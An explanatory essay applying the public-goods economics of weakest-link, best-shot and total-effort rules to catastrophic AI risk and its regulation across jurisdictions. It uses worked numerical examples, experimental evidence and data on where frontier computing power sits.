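# Weakest-link and best-shot structure of catastrophic AI risk across jurisdictions

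## What are weakest-link and best-shot public goods?

Weakest-link and best-shot are terms from the economics of public goods, which are benefits that everybody shares. They bear on whether the world's protection against an artificial intelligence (AI) catastrophe depends on the jurisdiction with the laxest rules or the one with the strictest. A jurisdiction is a territory with the power to set its own AI rules, such as a country, a US state or the European Union. One jurisdiction can contain another, as the United States contains California, and no world government has authority over them all.

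The rules concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some developers keep these systems on their own servers and sell access to them. Others release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters (the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves) so that anyone can copy, run and alter the model. A catastrophic failure is harm from an AI system on a scale that no single country could contain. It may result from misuse or from the system behaving in ways that its developer neither intended nor can stop.

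Economists call something a public good if one party's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from it. National defence is the usual example, according to a commentary in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future. One citizen's safety from invasion takes nothing from another's, and an army cannot defend a country while leaving out the households that did not pay. Protection against a catastrophic failure of AI has both features, because if somebody prevents the failure, every country escapes the harm, including those that did nothing.

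In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that people's contributions to a public good can combine in several ways. They can add up, as donations to a lighthouse fund do, which is what economists had long assumed. He called the formula that turns separate contributions into the amount available to all a "social composition function". A plainer name is "aggregation rule".

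### The island of Anarchia

Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, retells Hirshleifer's story of Anarchia, an imaginary low-lying island that will flood if the sea rises. Each inhabitant can build a stretch of dyke, but once the water tops the lowest stretch, it covers the whole island. Everyone therefore has only as much protection as the lowest stretch provides, and an owner who builds higher than that gains no extra protection.

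Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines how much of the public good everyone gets. Economists have found the same pattern in a convoy that crosses the ocean at the speed of its slowest ship, and in a line of people passing bricks. In all these cases, any participant can hold back the whole group, because good work by the others cannot make up for one failure.

Hirshleifer's best-shot rule describes the opposite situation, in which the largest contribution alone determines how much of the good everyone gets. It applies when a community stands to win a single prize of overwhelming importance and any member's effort might secure it for everyone. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, give the example of a research breakthrough that the greatest effort achieves for all, making the smaller efforts redundant.

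The total-effort rule is the older assumption that contributions add up. Under this rule, no single contributor can block the good or supply it for everyone else, unless that contributor is very large.

### The three formulas

Write x₁, x₂ and so on for the separate contributions, and X for the amount of the public good that everyone receives. The rules are then:

- Weakest-link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
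- Best-shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Total-effort: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

Suppose three jurisdictions contribute 2, 5 and 9 units of effort. These numbers, like all those in the worked examples below, are invented. The table shows how much everyone receives under each rule, and how much that amount grows if one of the three adds one unit.

| Rule | Everyone receives | Gain if the jurisdiction at 2 adds a unit | Gain if the jurisdiction at 5 adds a unit | Gain if the jurisdiction at 9 adds a unit |
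|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Best-shot | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total-effort | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Comparisons in the table are meaningful only along a row, where they show whose extra unit of effort does any good. The answer changes completely from one rule to the next. The second column does not rank the rules or show that total-effort is the safest, because a height of dyke and a sum of money are different kinds of quantity, and 16 of one need not be worth more than 2 of the other. The rules also differ in how strongly they tempt a contributor to leave the work to others.

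If three jurisdictions contribute 2, 5 and 9, and the lowest raises its contribution to 9, the weakest-link amount rises only from 2 to 5, because the jurisdiction at 5 is now the lowest. Raising the lowest contribution helps only until it reaches the next lowest. If instead a fourth jurisdiction joins the original three and contributes 1, the minimum falls from 2 to 1, the maximum stays at 9 and the sum rises from 16 to 17. A new member can never raise the minimum or lower the maximum, so enlarging the group can reduce the weakest-link amount and increase the best-shot amount even if existing members' contributions don't change.

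Eradicating a disease such as smallpox is a weakest-link problem because, according to the commentary in Resources, success requires the active cooperation of every country. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot problem because one successful interception protects everybody. *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015), a short article in Econ Focus, the magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, uses this example. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is a total-effort problem because the atmosphere responds to the sum of emissions, whichever country they come from.

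### Can an owner wall himself off?

Anarchia has become the standard illustration of the weakest-link rule, but Brooks thinks it is a bad one. He points out that nothing in the story stops a nervous owner from building a dyke around all of his own land, instead of only along his piece of the coast.

In his version, the island is a square with two owners, one holding the western half and the other the eastern. Each owner's coast is as long as two sides of the square. If the western owner also pays for a dyke down the middle of the island, which is one more side's length, he encloses his property and no longer depends on his neighbour. If the eastern owner builds a low dyke or none at all, the two have different amounts of protection, and the minimum of their efforts no longer describes what either of them gets.

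Brooks does not conclude that the owners should act separately. If they did, the western owner would build three sides' worth of dyke and the eastern owner two, since the eastern owner can use the middle wall without paying for it. That makes five in total, while a joint dyke around the island takes four. Once the islanders rely on the joint dyke, the weakest-link rule applies again, because an owner who raises only his own stretch gains nothing.

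The objection is sound, but its force depends on Brooks's choice of two owners. If two owners divide a circular island into equal wedges, the inner wall is shorter than either owner's coast, so self-protection is fairly cheap. With ten owners, one who wants to enclose his wedge needs inner walls about three times as long as his coast, although neighbours could share some of them if they could agree to. Opting out therefore becomes more expensive as the land is divided more finely. The criticism limits the rule to cases where no party can buy separate protection at a bearable price. Defining a catastrophic failure as harm that no single country could contain in effect assumes that such protection is unavailable. For smaller AI harms, that assumption may well be false.

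### The weaker-link case

The pure rules may also be too extreme. Arce and Sandler observe that strict weakest-link and strict best-shot goods are uncommon among the problems countries face together. Even the dyke need not be a pure case, because if the ground is uneven, a higher dyke on one part of the coast may keep some of the island dry when the sea comes in elsewhere. Similarly, a country that sprays its fields for pests more heavily than its neighbours do will be reinfested from across the border, but it will still lose fewer crops than it would have otherwise.

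Economists use a weaker-link rule for goods where the smallest contribution counts most but the others count too. Hirshleifer discussed cases between the sum and the minimum in a 1984 working paper, and Richard Cornes treated rules of this kind in a 1993 article, *Dyke Maintenance and Other Stories*. Arce and Sandler define a good as weaker-link if an extra unit from the lower contributor brings a greater benefit than an extra unit from the higher one.

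They illustrate the definition with two countries, each of which can contribute zero, one or two units. If one country contributes one unit and the other contributes nothing, each receives a benefit of 2, before costs. If the idle country then adds a unit, the benefit rises to 4. If the active country adds a second unit instead, the benefit rises only to 3. The idle country's unit therefore adds twice as much as the active country's second unit, though the second unit still adds something. Under a strict weakest-link rule, the benefit would stay at zero while one country was idle, whether the other contributed one unit or two.

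There is more than one way to write a weaker-link rule as a formula. The simplest comes from Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a brief correction to his 1983 article of the same name. He ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If every weight is 1, this is the total-effort rule. If the first weight is 1 and the rest are 0, it is the weakest-link rule. Weights that shrink along the ranking give intermediate cases. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, contributions of 2, 5 and 9 yield 2 + 2.5 + 2.25, or 6.75. An extra unit then adds 1 if it comes from the jurisdiction contributing least and ¼ if it comes from the one contributing most.

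Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, use a smoother formula, which economists know as the constant-elasticity form. It raises each contribution to a power r, takes a weighted sum of the results, and then undoes the power:

X = (b₁x₁ʳ + b₂x₂ʳ + … + bₙxₙʳ)^(1/r)

The exponent r determines how strongly the result depends on the smallest or largest contribution. Give each of the three jurisdictions a weight of one third. At r = 1, the formula returns the plain average of 2, 5 and 9, which is 5.33. This is the total-effort rule on a different scale. Lowering r moves the result towards the smallest contribution. It is 3.70 at r = −1 and 2.49 at r = −5, and it approaches 2 as r falls without limit. Raising r moves the result towards the largest contribution. It is 7.30 at r = 5 and eventually approaches 9. Weakest-link and best-shot are the two ends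 of this range, and total-effort lies between them. Values of r above 1 describe what economists call better-shot goods, in which the largest contribution counts most but smaller ones still help. Arce and Sandler give the example of polio vaccines. The world had two, Jonas Salk's and Albert Sabin's, and got some benefit from the second-best as well as from the best.

The two formulas give very different results when somebody contributes nothing. If the 2 is replaced by 0, Hirshleifer's weights of 1, ½ and ¼ give 4.75, so the absentee does a good deal of damage but the others keep most of their protection. Cornes and Hartley's formula gives zero whenever r is negative, so one absentee wipes out everyone else's efforts, as on Anarchia. Arce and Sandler's definition is consistent with Hirshleifer's weights here, since it expressly allows one party's effort to do some good while the other provides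 nothing. Two people can therefore agree that a problem is "weaker-link" and still disagree about whether a single jurisdiction with no rules would be a nuisance or a disaster.

The label also applies to a particular activity, and activities within one field can follow different rules. Arce and Sandler class vaccine development as better-shot, but they list disease control among the problems that weaker-link and better-shot goods describe, and eradication, the most demanding form of control, depends on every country. They class verifying compliance with an international treaty as better-shot and enforcing the treaty as weaker-link. If one country's instruments detect a violation, all the parties can learn of it. Their example for enforcement is the smuggling of endangered species and ozone-depleting chemicals, where a trader who meets strict inspectors in most ports can look for a port where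 inspectors are lax.

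## Who pays for safety under each rule?

Under any aggregation rule, whether anyone contributes depends on what safety is worth to each party, what it costs, and what each party expects the others to do. The economist Hal Varian built a small model of this problem in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. He had in mind teams of programmers and administrators who keep a computer system running, but the algebra also works if the parties are jurisdictions.

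### Varian's model

Each party i places a value vᵢ on success, which for AI means that no catastrophe occurs, and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort xᵢ. As before, X is the amount that the aggregation rule yields, and P(X) is the probability of success. More effort always raises P, but each extra unit raises it by less than the one before. Party i's payoff is:

vᵢP(X) − cᵢxᵢ

Each party picks the effort that gives it the highest payoff, taking the others' efforts as given. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium if no party would gain by changing only its own effort.

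A party that can't rely on anyone else adds effort until the last unit is worth exactly what it costs, where vᵢP′(x) = cᵢ. How much effort it makes depends only on the ratio of vᵢ to cᵢ, so a jurisdiction may do little because it doesn't care much about safety or because safety is expensive for it.

This example uses invented numbers for three jurisdictions, A, B and C. Effort x produces safety P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), so one unit gives 63% safety, two units give 86%, and no finite amount gives certainty. Each jurisdiction values success at 1, and a unit of effort costs A 0.05, B 0.10 and C 0.50. The slope of P is e^(−x), so a jurisdiction acting alone stops adding effort when e^(−x) equals its unit cost, c. Its effort is then ln(1/c), which gives safety of 1 − c.

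| Jurisdiction | Cost per unit | Effort it would choose alone | Resulting safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 3.00 | 95% |
| B | 0.10 | 2.30 | 90% |
| C | 0.50 | 0.69 | 50% |

### Free riding under total-effort and best-shot

Under the total-effort rule, A supplies its 3.00 units and the other two supply nothing. B would have stopped at 90% and C at 50%, so neither has a reason to add to A's 95%. This is the only equilibrium. Varian shows that the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost always supplies all the effort, except when there is a tie. A's payoff is 0.80 after costs, while B and C each get 0.95 because they supply nothing.

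A also stops too early, because it counts only its own benefit. To maximize the combined payoff of all three, A would have to continue until 3e^(−x) = 0.05, which gives 98.3% safety.

Under best-shot, A supplying alone is an equilibrium, but so is B supplying 90% safety while A does nothing. Varian omits the second equilibrium and treats best-shot as equivalent to total-effort, with the same single contributor. Under total-effort, A would add 0.69 units to B's effort, at a cost of about 0.03, for a gain of 0.05. Under best-shot, A's effort counts only if it exceeds B's, so A would have to put in the full 3.00 units, at a cost of 0.15, for the same gain, and is better off leaving the effort to B. C cannot be the sole supplier, because at 50% safety both A and B would gain by stepping in.

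The best-shot rule therefore leads to a standoff as well as a shortfall in safety. A and B would each rather the other did the work, and if B gives in first, the world gets less safety at a higher cost (90% for 0.23, instead of 95% for 0.15 if A does).

The order in which parties act can decide who does the work. Varian also considers parties that move in turn, each seeing what the earlier ones did. If A goes first and visibly does nothing, B has to supply the 90% itself, and the same happens under total-effort. Under these two rules, moving in turn never gives more safety than moving at the same time, and it can give less. Varian advises making the party with less to gain commit first, because the party with more to gain can then still do the work.

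### Mutual assurance under weakest-link

Under the weakest-link rule, any effort that A makes beyond C's adds no safety. Each jurisdiction therefore matches the lowest effort among the others, up to the level it would have chosen alone. Any common effort from 0 to 0.69 is an equilibrium. The best equilibrium gives 50% safety, a limit set by C, although A and B would be willing to make far more effort.

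Under the weakest-link rule, the problem is mutual assurance, because each party will do its share only if it trusts the others to do theirs. Free riding is not a problem, since if C slackens, its own safety falls with everyone else's. Doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because one party's effort is pointless when another makes none. All three prefer the 50% outcome, which gives them payoffs of 0.47, 0.43 and 0.15 instead of zero, but they may not reach it.

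Varian thinks it natural to expect the best equilibrium, since it leaves every party better off than the others do. He has a stronger argument when the parties move in turn. A jurisdiction that goes first knows that the others will match its effort up to C's limit, so it can safely make 0.69 units of effort, and the bad equilibria disappear. Visible early action therefore helps under the weakest-link rule, but under the total-effort and best-shot rules, moving first can let a jurisdiction leave the effort to others.

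| Rule | Who contributes | Safety when each decides for itself | Safety with the highest combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total-effort | A | 95% | 98.3% |
| Best-shot | A, or B in its place | 95% or 90% | 98.3% |
| Weakest-link | All three | Anything from 0% to 50% | 78.3% |

The last column is lower for weakest-link because safety costs more to produce under that rule, so even a perfectly cooperative world would accept more risk. All three must add a unit to raise safety by one unit, at a combined cost of 0.65. Under total-effort, A can add that unit alone for 0.05.

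### Paying the weakest party

To get from 50% to 78% safety, all three jurisdictions must raise their effort from 0.69 to 1.53. C's cost would rise from 0.35 to 0.76, and that increase is more than the extra safety is worth to C.

| Jurisdiction | Payoff at 50% safety | Payoff at 78% safety | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.47 | 0.71 | +0.24 |
| B | 0.43 | 0.63 | +0.20 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.02 | −0.13 |

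A gains more from C's extra effort than C loses, so A could pay C, say, 0.18 to make it, and both would be better off. The payment has to be conditional on the effort, because an unconditional gift would leave C's cost per unit at 0.50, and C would keep the money and stay at 0.69.

How much A must pay depends on the condition attached to the payment. If A pays a lump sum only when C reaches 1.53, a little over 0.13 is enough. If A instead subsidises each unit of C's effort, it must cut C's cost per unit from 0.50 to about 0.22 for C to choose 1.53. That subsidy comes to 0.43, which is more than A's whole gain and nearly as much as A's and B's gains combined, largely because A also pays for effort that C would have made anyway. The lump sum is cheaper, but A must be able to check that C has reached the agreed level.

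B gains 0.20 from the deal whether or not it contributes, so A and B may each wait for the other to pay C. The weakest-link rule removes free riding on effort, but not on funding the transfer. Real transfers between states face the same problem.

A's alternative is to leave. Brooks, who objected that an owner in the island story can wall off his own land, finds similar exits in other stock examples. Wartime Atlantic convoys would leave behind a ship with engine trouble, and the liner Queen Mary made most of the crossing without escorts, relying on its speed.

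Suppose that A, in the worked example, can buy protection that depends on nobody else, at a higher price per unit. A does better alone than in the 50% equilibrium as long as that price is below about 0.21, roughly four times what A normally pays. If A can instead lift C to 78% for the minimum payment, the limit falls to about three times the normal price. Brooks's objection therefore applies even where separate protection is quite costly, though not to a catastrophe that no country can keep out.

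### Larger groups and hidden costs

If a fourth jurisdiction joins with a cost of 0.80 per unit, the best weakest-link equilibrium drops from 50% to 20%, while total-effort safety stays at 95%. If the newcomer's cost is 0.02 instead, total-effort safety rises to 98% and weakest-link safety stays at 50%. With more parties, it is more likely that one has a very low cost and another a very high one. Varian concludes that systems become more reliable as they grow under total-effort and less reliable under weakest-link.

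If the parties are instead identical, each with a cost of 0.10, the best equilibrium under weakest-link is 90% whether there are three parties or ten, which is also the level they would choose together. Under total-effort, voluntary contributions again stop at 90%, but the level with the highest combined payoff rises to 97% for three parties and 99% for ten, because each unit of effort benefits more parties. Adding parties therefore makes free riding more wasteful under total-effort, while under weakest-link it only means that each party has to trust more others.

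The analysis so far has assumed that every party knows the others' costs. Barbieri and Malueg (2011), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, drop that assumption for weakest-link goods. Their motivating example is two countries trying to stop a common enemy from acquiring advanced weapons, which the enemy will seek from the least guarded source. Each country knows its own costs but can only guess at its neighbour's, so it makes less effort than it would like, in case the neighbour's costs are high and the extra effort is wasted.

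The loss can be large. In one family of Barbieri and Malueg's examples, the expected amount of the public good is 1 minus the number of parties times their average cost, on a scale where 1 is the most that anybody would want. If the average cost is 0.1 (an invented figure), with most parties' costs close to zero and a few much higher, two parties provide 0.80 on average and nine provide only 0.10. If they could all see one another's costs and settled on the best equilibrium, two parties would provide 0.82 on average and nine would provide 0.50.

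Talking beforehand can fix this. Barbieri and Malueg show that if parties can report their exact costs, there is an equilibrium in which they report truthfully and reach the same result as they would with full information. If secrecy limits them to signalling roughly whether conditions are favourable or unfavourable, no truthful equilibrium exists.

### Why strict liability fails

Another way to make a party do more is to charge it for the harm others suffer. Varian compares two legal rules. Under strict liability, a party pays for the damage however careful it has been. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if its care fell short of a standard set by a court.

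Strict liability works well for total-effort goods in Varian's model. If a failure occurs, A loses 1 and owes 1 each to B and C. A therefore weighs the full loss of 3 and raises its effort to the efficient 98.3%. B and C do nothing because their compensation is guaranteed, which is efficient because A can do the job at lower cost. He warns that the result is delicate, because a party that expects too much compensation might welcome the injury.

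For weakest-link goods, the same guarantee that A will compensate C in full gives C a value of 1 whether or not the catastrophe happens. C then has no reason to spend anything on prevention, and when its effort falls to zero, everyone's safety does too.

A negligence rule avoids this by keeping every party at risk of liability. Suppose the court sets the standard at 1.53 units, the efficient level, and A and B meet it. If C stays at 0.69, it has a 50% chance of owing 2, which lowers its expected payoff from 0.15 to −0.85. If it meets the standard, it gets 0.02 and owes nothing, so it complies. Other equilibria remain, as they always do in the weakest-link case, but Varian points out that the legal standard gives the parties an obvious number to settle on.

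Negligence and payment both lead to 78% safety in the example, but C bears the cost under negligence, while A can bear it under payment. This difference matters when no court has authority over all the parties. A national government can impose a negligence rule on firms within its borders, but a sovereign C would give up 0.15 for 0.02 by accepting the court, so it has good reason to refuse. Damages also work only if the defendant can still pay, which is doubtful after a catastrophe.

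### Evidence from the laboratory

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested these predictions on experimental subjects under all three rules in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. The theory predicts the least free riding under weakest-link and the most under best-shot. When subjects contributed one after another, their behaviour strongly confirmed the predictions for every rule. When they submitted sealed bids at the same time, they made only some progress towards the theoretical ideal.

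The best-known result is much gloomier. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups play a weakest-link game repeatedly without talking to one another. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the design in detail. The players were undergraduates at Texas A&M University, in groups of 14 to 16. In each round, every student chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned:

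$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort)

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10. After each round, the players normally learned only the lowest effort anyone had chosen.

The students' first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72% had reached the lowest effort. The experimenters next made effort free, which removed the risk in choosing 7, and by the fifth round 96% had chosen it. When they restored the cost, 84% of the students reached the lowest effort within five rounds. The students evidently understood the game and had just seen the group do well, but they stopped trusting each other once they could lose money by it again. Telling them every player's choice, instead of only the lowest, seems to have made little difference.

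Pairs behaved differently. Among students who kept the same partner throughout, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds, but effort showed no clear trend when partners changed every round.

The payoffs help explain why group size mattered so much. Suppose a student is choosing between 7 and 1 and expects everyone else to pick one of those two numbers. Whatever the group size, choosing 7 has the higher expected payoff if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. With one partner, the student must be more than 50% confident that this person will choose 7. With 15 others choosing independently, the student must be more than 95% confident in each of them.

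These experiments show that a group can fail at a weakest-link task even when its members' interests coincide, but they don't measure how often states would fail. States might fail less often, because governments can negotiate, sign treaties, inspect one another and offer payments, none of which the students could do. A few large powers with long dealings may also resemble the fixed pairs more than the groups of 15. Other differences might make states fail more often. The students all had the same costs, so none was in C's position of lacking a reason to reach 7, and each decided alone, while a government needs the support of its voters and industries. Economists also disagree about whether coordination failure is as common as the early experiments suggested.

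A more recent experiment added a threshold below which everyone suffers a large loss, and uncertainty about where that threshold lies, both of which matter for catastrophic risk. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024, *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*) ran it with 580 university students in Vienna, in groups of ten. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. Contributing cost €0.10 per token for the first ten and €0.50 per token for the rest, and each contributed token paid every group member €0.05. If the group missed the threshold, every member lost €15.

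In the weakest-link version, every student had to reach the threshold individually, while in the total-effort version only the group's total had to reach it. Some groups knew the threshold exactly (15 tokens each, or 150 in total). Others knew only a range, which at its widest ran from 10 to 20 tokens each, or 100 to 200 in total.

Weakest-link groups were highly successful at reaching the threshold when they knew what it was, but almost never reached it when they did not. When uncertainty was widest, one more token from everyone would have cut each member's expected loss by about €1.36 and cost each member at most €0.50. But a student who gave that extra token while another held back gained very little. Under total-effort, doubt about the threshold made no significant difference, although earlier experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had found that it seriously hurt groups under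 that rule too. Carlsson and colleagues could not fully explain the discrepancy.

Students could also announce, before the second of two rounds, how much they meant to give and how much the group should give. These pledges were not binding, but they made groups more likely to reach the threshold under both rules, especially weakest-link. Students were more likely to keep a pledge if others had made similar ones. This modestly supports unenforceable declarations between jurisdictions, provided that their shared problem is one of assurance. Under best-shot, one jurisdiction's promise to contribute may lead the others to do less.

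### When a floor on one firm lets another cut back

A regulator can also order one party to do more, but whether this helps depends on how the others respond. In the three-jurisdiction example, suppose a binding agreement forces C to raise its effort to 1.00 unit. Under weakest-link, A and B can now usefully match it, and safety in the best equilibrium rises from 50% to 63%. Under total-effort, A cuts its own effort from 3.00 to 2.00, so safety stays at 95% and the burden shifts from A, which can provide safety more easily, to C, which finds it harder.

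*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025; published in PNAS in 2026) models two firms that develop an AI product in sequence. A generalist builds a general-purpose system and brings it to some level of safety. A specialist then adapts the system for a particular use and can add more safety. The firms share revenue that is proportional to the product's final safety, and each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

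If the revenue and cost parameters are 1, as in Laufer and colleagues' worked case, and the firms share revenue equally, each firm adds 0.25 without regulation, and the product reaches a safety level of 0.50. If a regulator requires only the specialist to deliver a product with safety of at least 0.49, the generalist can stop investing in safety, because the law obliges the specialist to make up the difference. The specialist raises safety only to 0.49, just below the unregulated level. The generalist's payoff rises from 0.19 to 0.245, and the specialist's falls from 0.19 to almost nothing.

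The drop in safety looks small only because the floor is so close to 0.50. With these numbers, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers the product's safety to the level of the floor, so a floor of 0.38 would lower it to 0.38. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, and one above 0.50 cannot reduce safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the specialist will reduce safety however the firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. The proof covers the version of the model in which safety is the only attribute, but they find the same effect in simulations where the firms also invest in performance.

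The mechanism depends on the firms' contributions adding up. The specialist's work can replace the generalist's, so the generalist, which moves first, can do less and leave the rest to the specialist. If the smaller contribution alone determined the product's safety, the generalist would gain nothing by doing less.

Laufer and colleagues propose regulating both firms. In the worked case, a safety floor of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the finished product doubles the product's safety and gives both firms higher payoffs than they would get without regulation. The firms could not reach this outcome by promising it to each other, because once the generalist has spent its money, the specialist does better by adding only 0.25. The floors make the promise credible, which may be why some AI companies ask for regulation. If the firms are in different jurisdictions, two regulators have to agree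 on both floors, or one of them has to find a way to bind a firm abroad.

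## Is catastrophic AI risk a weakest-link problem?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a single developer anywhere would kill everybody by building superintelligence, an AI that outperforms people at practically every mental task. On this view, a jurisdiction can contribute only by preventing anyone from building such a system on its territory. If a jurisdiction that succeeds counts as 1 and one that fails counts as 0, the world's protection equals the smallest of those numbers, which is the weakest-link rule in its strictest form. If nine out of ten jurisdictions stopped their developers and the tenth did not, the nine would only delay the catastrophe.

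*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes this claim more tentatively, saying that AI development may leave the outcome to the least cautious actor.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, apply a different rule to each part of AI safety. They treat basic safety capabilities and monitoring as weakest-link, because unsafe development in any one place could endanger everyone, as a new disease can. They treat technical breakthroughs as best-shot. One of their examples is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Once somebody had made it work for AI, others could use it too. They class common standards for assessing safety as aggregate effort, their term for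 the total-effort rule, and compare these standards to the rules against ozone-depleting chemicals, which needed both producing and consuming nations to take part.

The paper gives each rule only a paragraph, and its case for the weakest-link label is incomplete. If unsafe development anywhere can harm everyone, every jurisdiction is a possible source of catastrophe, but that doesn't mean only the laxest one matters. If ten countries pollute the same sea, a clean-up by any one of them helps. Whether AI risk works like the sea or like the dyke on Anarchia depends on how the risks from different jurisdictions combine.

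### How separate risks combine

Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the chance that each jurisdiction causes a catastrophe in a given year. Suppose also that failures are independent, so that a failure in one place makes a failure elsewhere neither more nor less likely. The world then gets through the year only if every jurisdiction does, and the chance of that is a product:

P(no catastrophe) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

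The table applies the formula to two imaginary worlds with three jurisdictions each. All the risks are invented.

| Yearly risk in each jurisdiction | Change | Chance of a catastrophe somewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 1%, 10% | None | 11.8% |
| 1%, 1%, 5% | Halve the largest risk | 6.9% |
| 0%, 0%, 10% | Remove both small risks | 10.0% |
| 4%, 4%, 4% | None | 11.5% |
| 2%, 4%, 4% | Halve one risk | 9.7% |
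| 2%, 2%, 2% | Halve all three | 5.9% |

In the unequal world, the weakest-link rule is a good approximation, because halving the one large risk lowers the chance of a catastrophe far more than eliminating both small ones. Over ten years, that chance would be 71% if nothing changed, 65% without the two small risks, and 51% with the large one halved.

The equal world is almost exactly as dangerous overall, but it has no weakest link. Halving any one jurisdiction's risk lowers the total by less than two points, and a large improvement requires all three to act. The weakest-link picture therefore holds only when risks are very unequal, and one cannot infer from the total risk whether they are.

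When the individual risks are small, the product formula gives nearly the same total as adding them. In the unequal world, the risks sum to 12%, while the formula gives 11.8%. Risks from separate jurisdictions therefore add up much as contributions do under the total-effort rule. The laxest jurisdiction matters more only if the same effort reduces risk more there.

Catastrophic AI risk may well be a weakest-link problem. The three jurisdictions in the first worked example contribute 2, 5 and 9 units of effort. If a jurisdiction making no effort has a 40% yearly risk, and each unit of effort halves that risk, their yearly risks are 10%, 1.25% and 0.08%. One more unit from the lowest contributor reduces the world's total risk by 4.9 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points from the middle contributor and 0.03 from the highest. Arce and Sandler call a good with this pattern a weaker-link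 good.

If a unit of effort instead removes one percentage point of risk in any jurisdiction, the advantage nearly disappears. In the unequal world, cutting the 10% risk to 9% lowers the total by 0.98 points, and cutting one of the 1% risks to zero lowers it by 0.89. The first assumption seems more realistic for a jurisdiction that has skipped cheap, basic precautions than for one that is lax because safety is expensive there, like jurisdiction C in Varian's model.

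Yudkowsky and Soares's position is an extreme case of the same formula. If one builder carries a 99% risk, the others' 1% risks hardly affect the total. If three builders each carry a 99% risk, stopping two still leaves a 99% risk. Much of the disagreement over whether AI is a weakest-link problem is therefore about how dangerous a single builder would be.

### Activity as well as laxity

A jurisdiction's yearly risk also depends on how much dangerous work goes on there. If it hosts m training runs in a year (a training run is the long computation that produces a new model), and each has an independent chance q of ending in catastrophe, its yearly risk is:

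p = 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

Suppose a strict jurisdiction hosts 20 runs a year, each with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, and a lax one hosts a single run with a 5% chance. The lax jurisdiction's run is ten times as risky as any one run in the strict jurisdiction, but the strict jurisdiction has the higher yearly risk, at 9.5%. Its yearly risk would exceed the lax jurisdiction's with as few as 11 runs.

Together, the two jurisdictions produce a 14.1% chance of catastrophe. Halving the risk of the lax jurisdiction's only run lowers that to 11.8%, while halving the risk of each run in the strict jurisdiction lowers it to 9.6%. The second improvement may cost more, because it covers 20 runs and the easy precautions are already in place. Still, someone who looked for the weakest link by comparing only how strict the rules are would pick the wrong jurisdiction.

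Activity can be measured by the number of copies running as well as by the number of training runs. The number of copies could matter more, because a system that behaves well in training may do harm later, when millions of people use it or its developer runs thousands of copies. The argument is the same for either measure.

### Who can build frontier AI today

Very few jurisdictions host much frontier development. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection by the research institute Epoch AI, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. In an older Epoch AI count, which covers only large clusters of AI chips, the United States had about three-quarters of total performance in May 2025 and China had 15%. Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in high-performance computing, had marginal shares.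 Nicolas Miailhe puts the European Union's share of computing capacity at about 5% in *AI race needs a brake pedal*, a September 2026 opinion piece in The Korea Times.

Models follow a similar pattern. Poleg's chart series *Old/New* totals, by country, the computing power used to train the models in Epoch AI's database of notable AI systems. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated total for frontier models.

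The number of companies is small too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all American, together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Belfield (2024) argued in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that international rules for frontier AI could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies, because a frontier training run would soon cost billions of dollars and then tens of billions. He thought no university, start-up or open-source group could raise that much.

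If dangerous activity were proportional to computing power, the United States would have about seven times as much of it as China. Chinese activity would then have to be about seven times as risky per unit as American activity for China to contribute as much total danger. This ratio is only a rough guide, because Epoch AI also finds that a lot of the world's AI computing power is not used by the leading frontier developers. Much of that power does ordinary commercial work that may carry no catastrophic risk.

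China's share is also hard to measure. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought in AI chips equal in computing power to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, which are made by the American company Nvidia. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

It is also not always clear which jurisdiction a computer belongs to. Epoch AI's list of planned clusters includes a huge campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and operate with several American companies. The Emirates could regulate the site and the United States could regulate the American companies, so the laxer rules would not necessarily determine how safe the work is.

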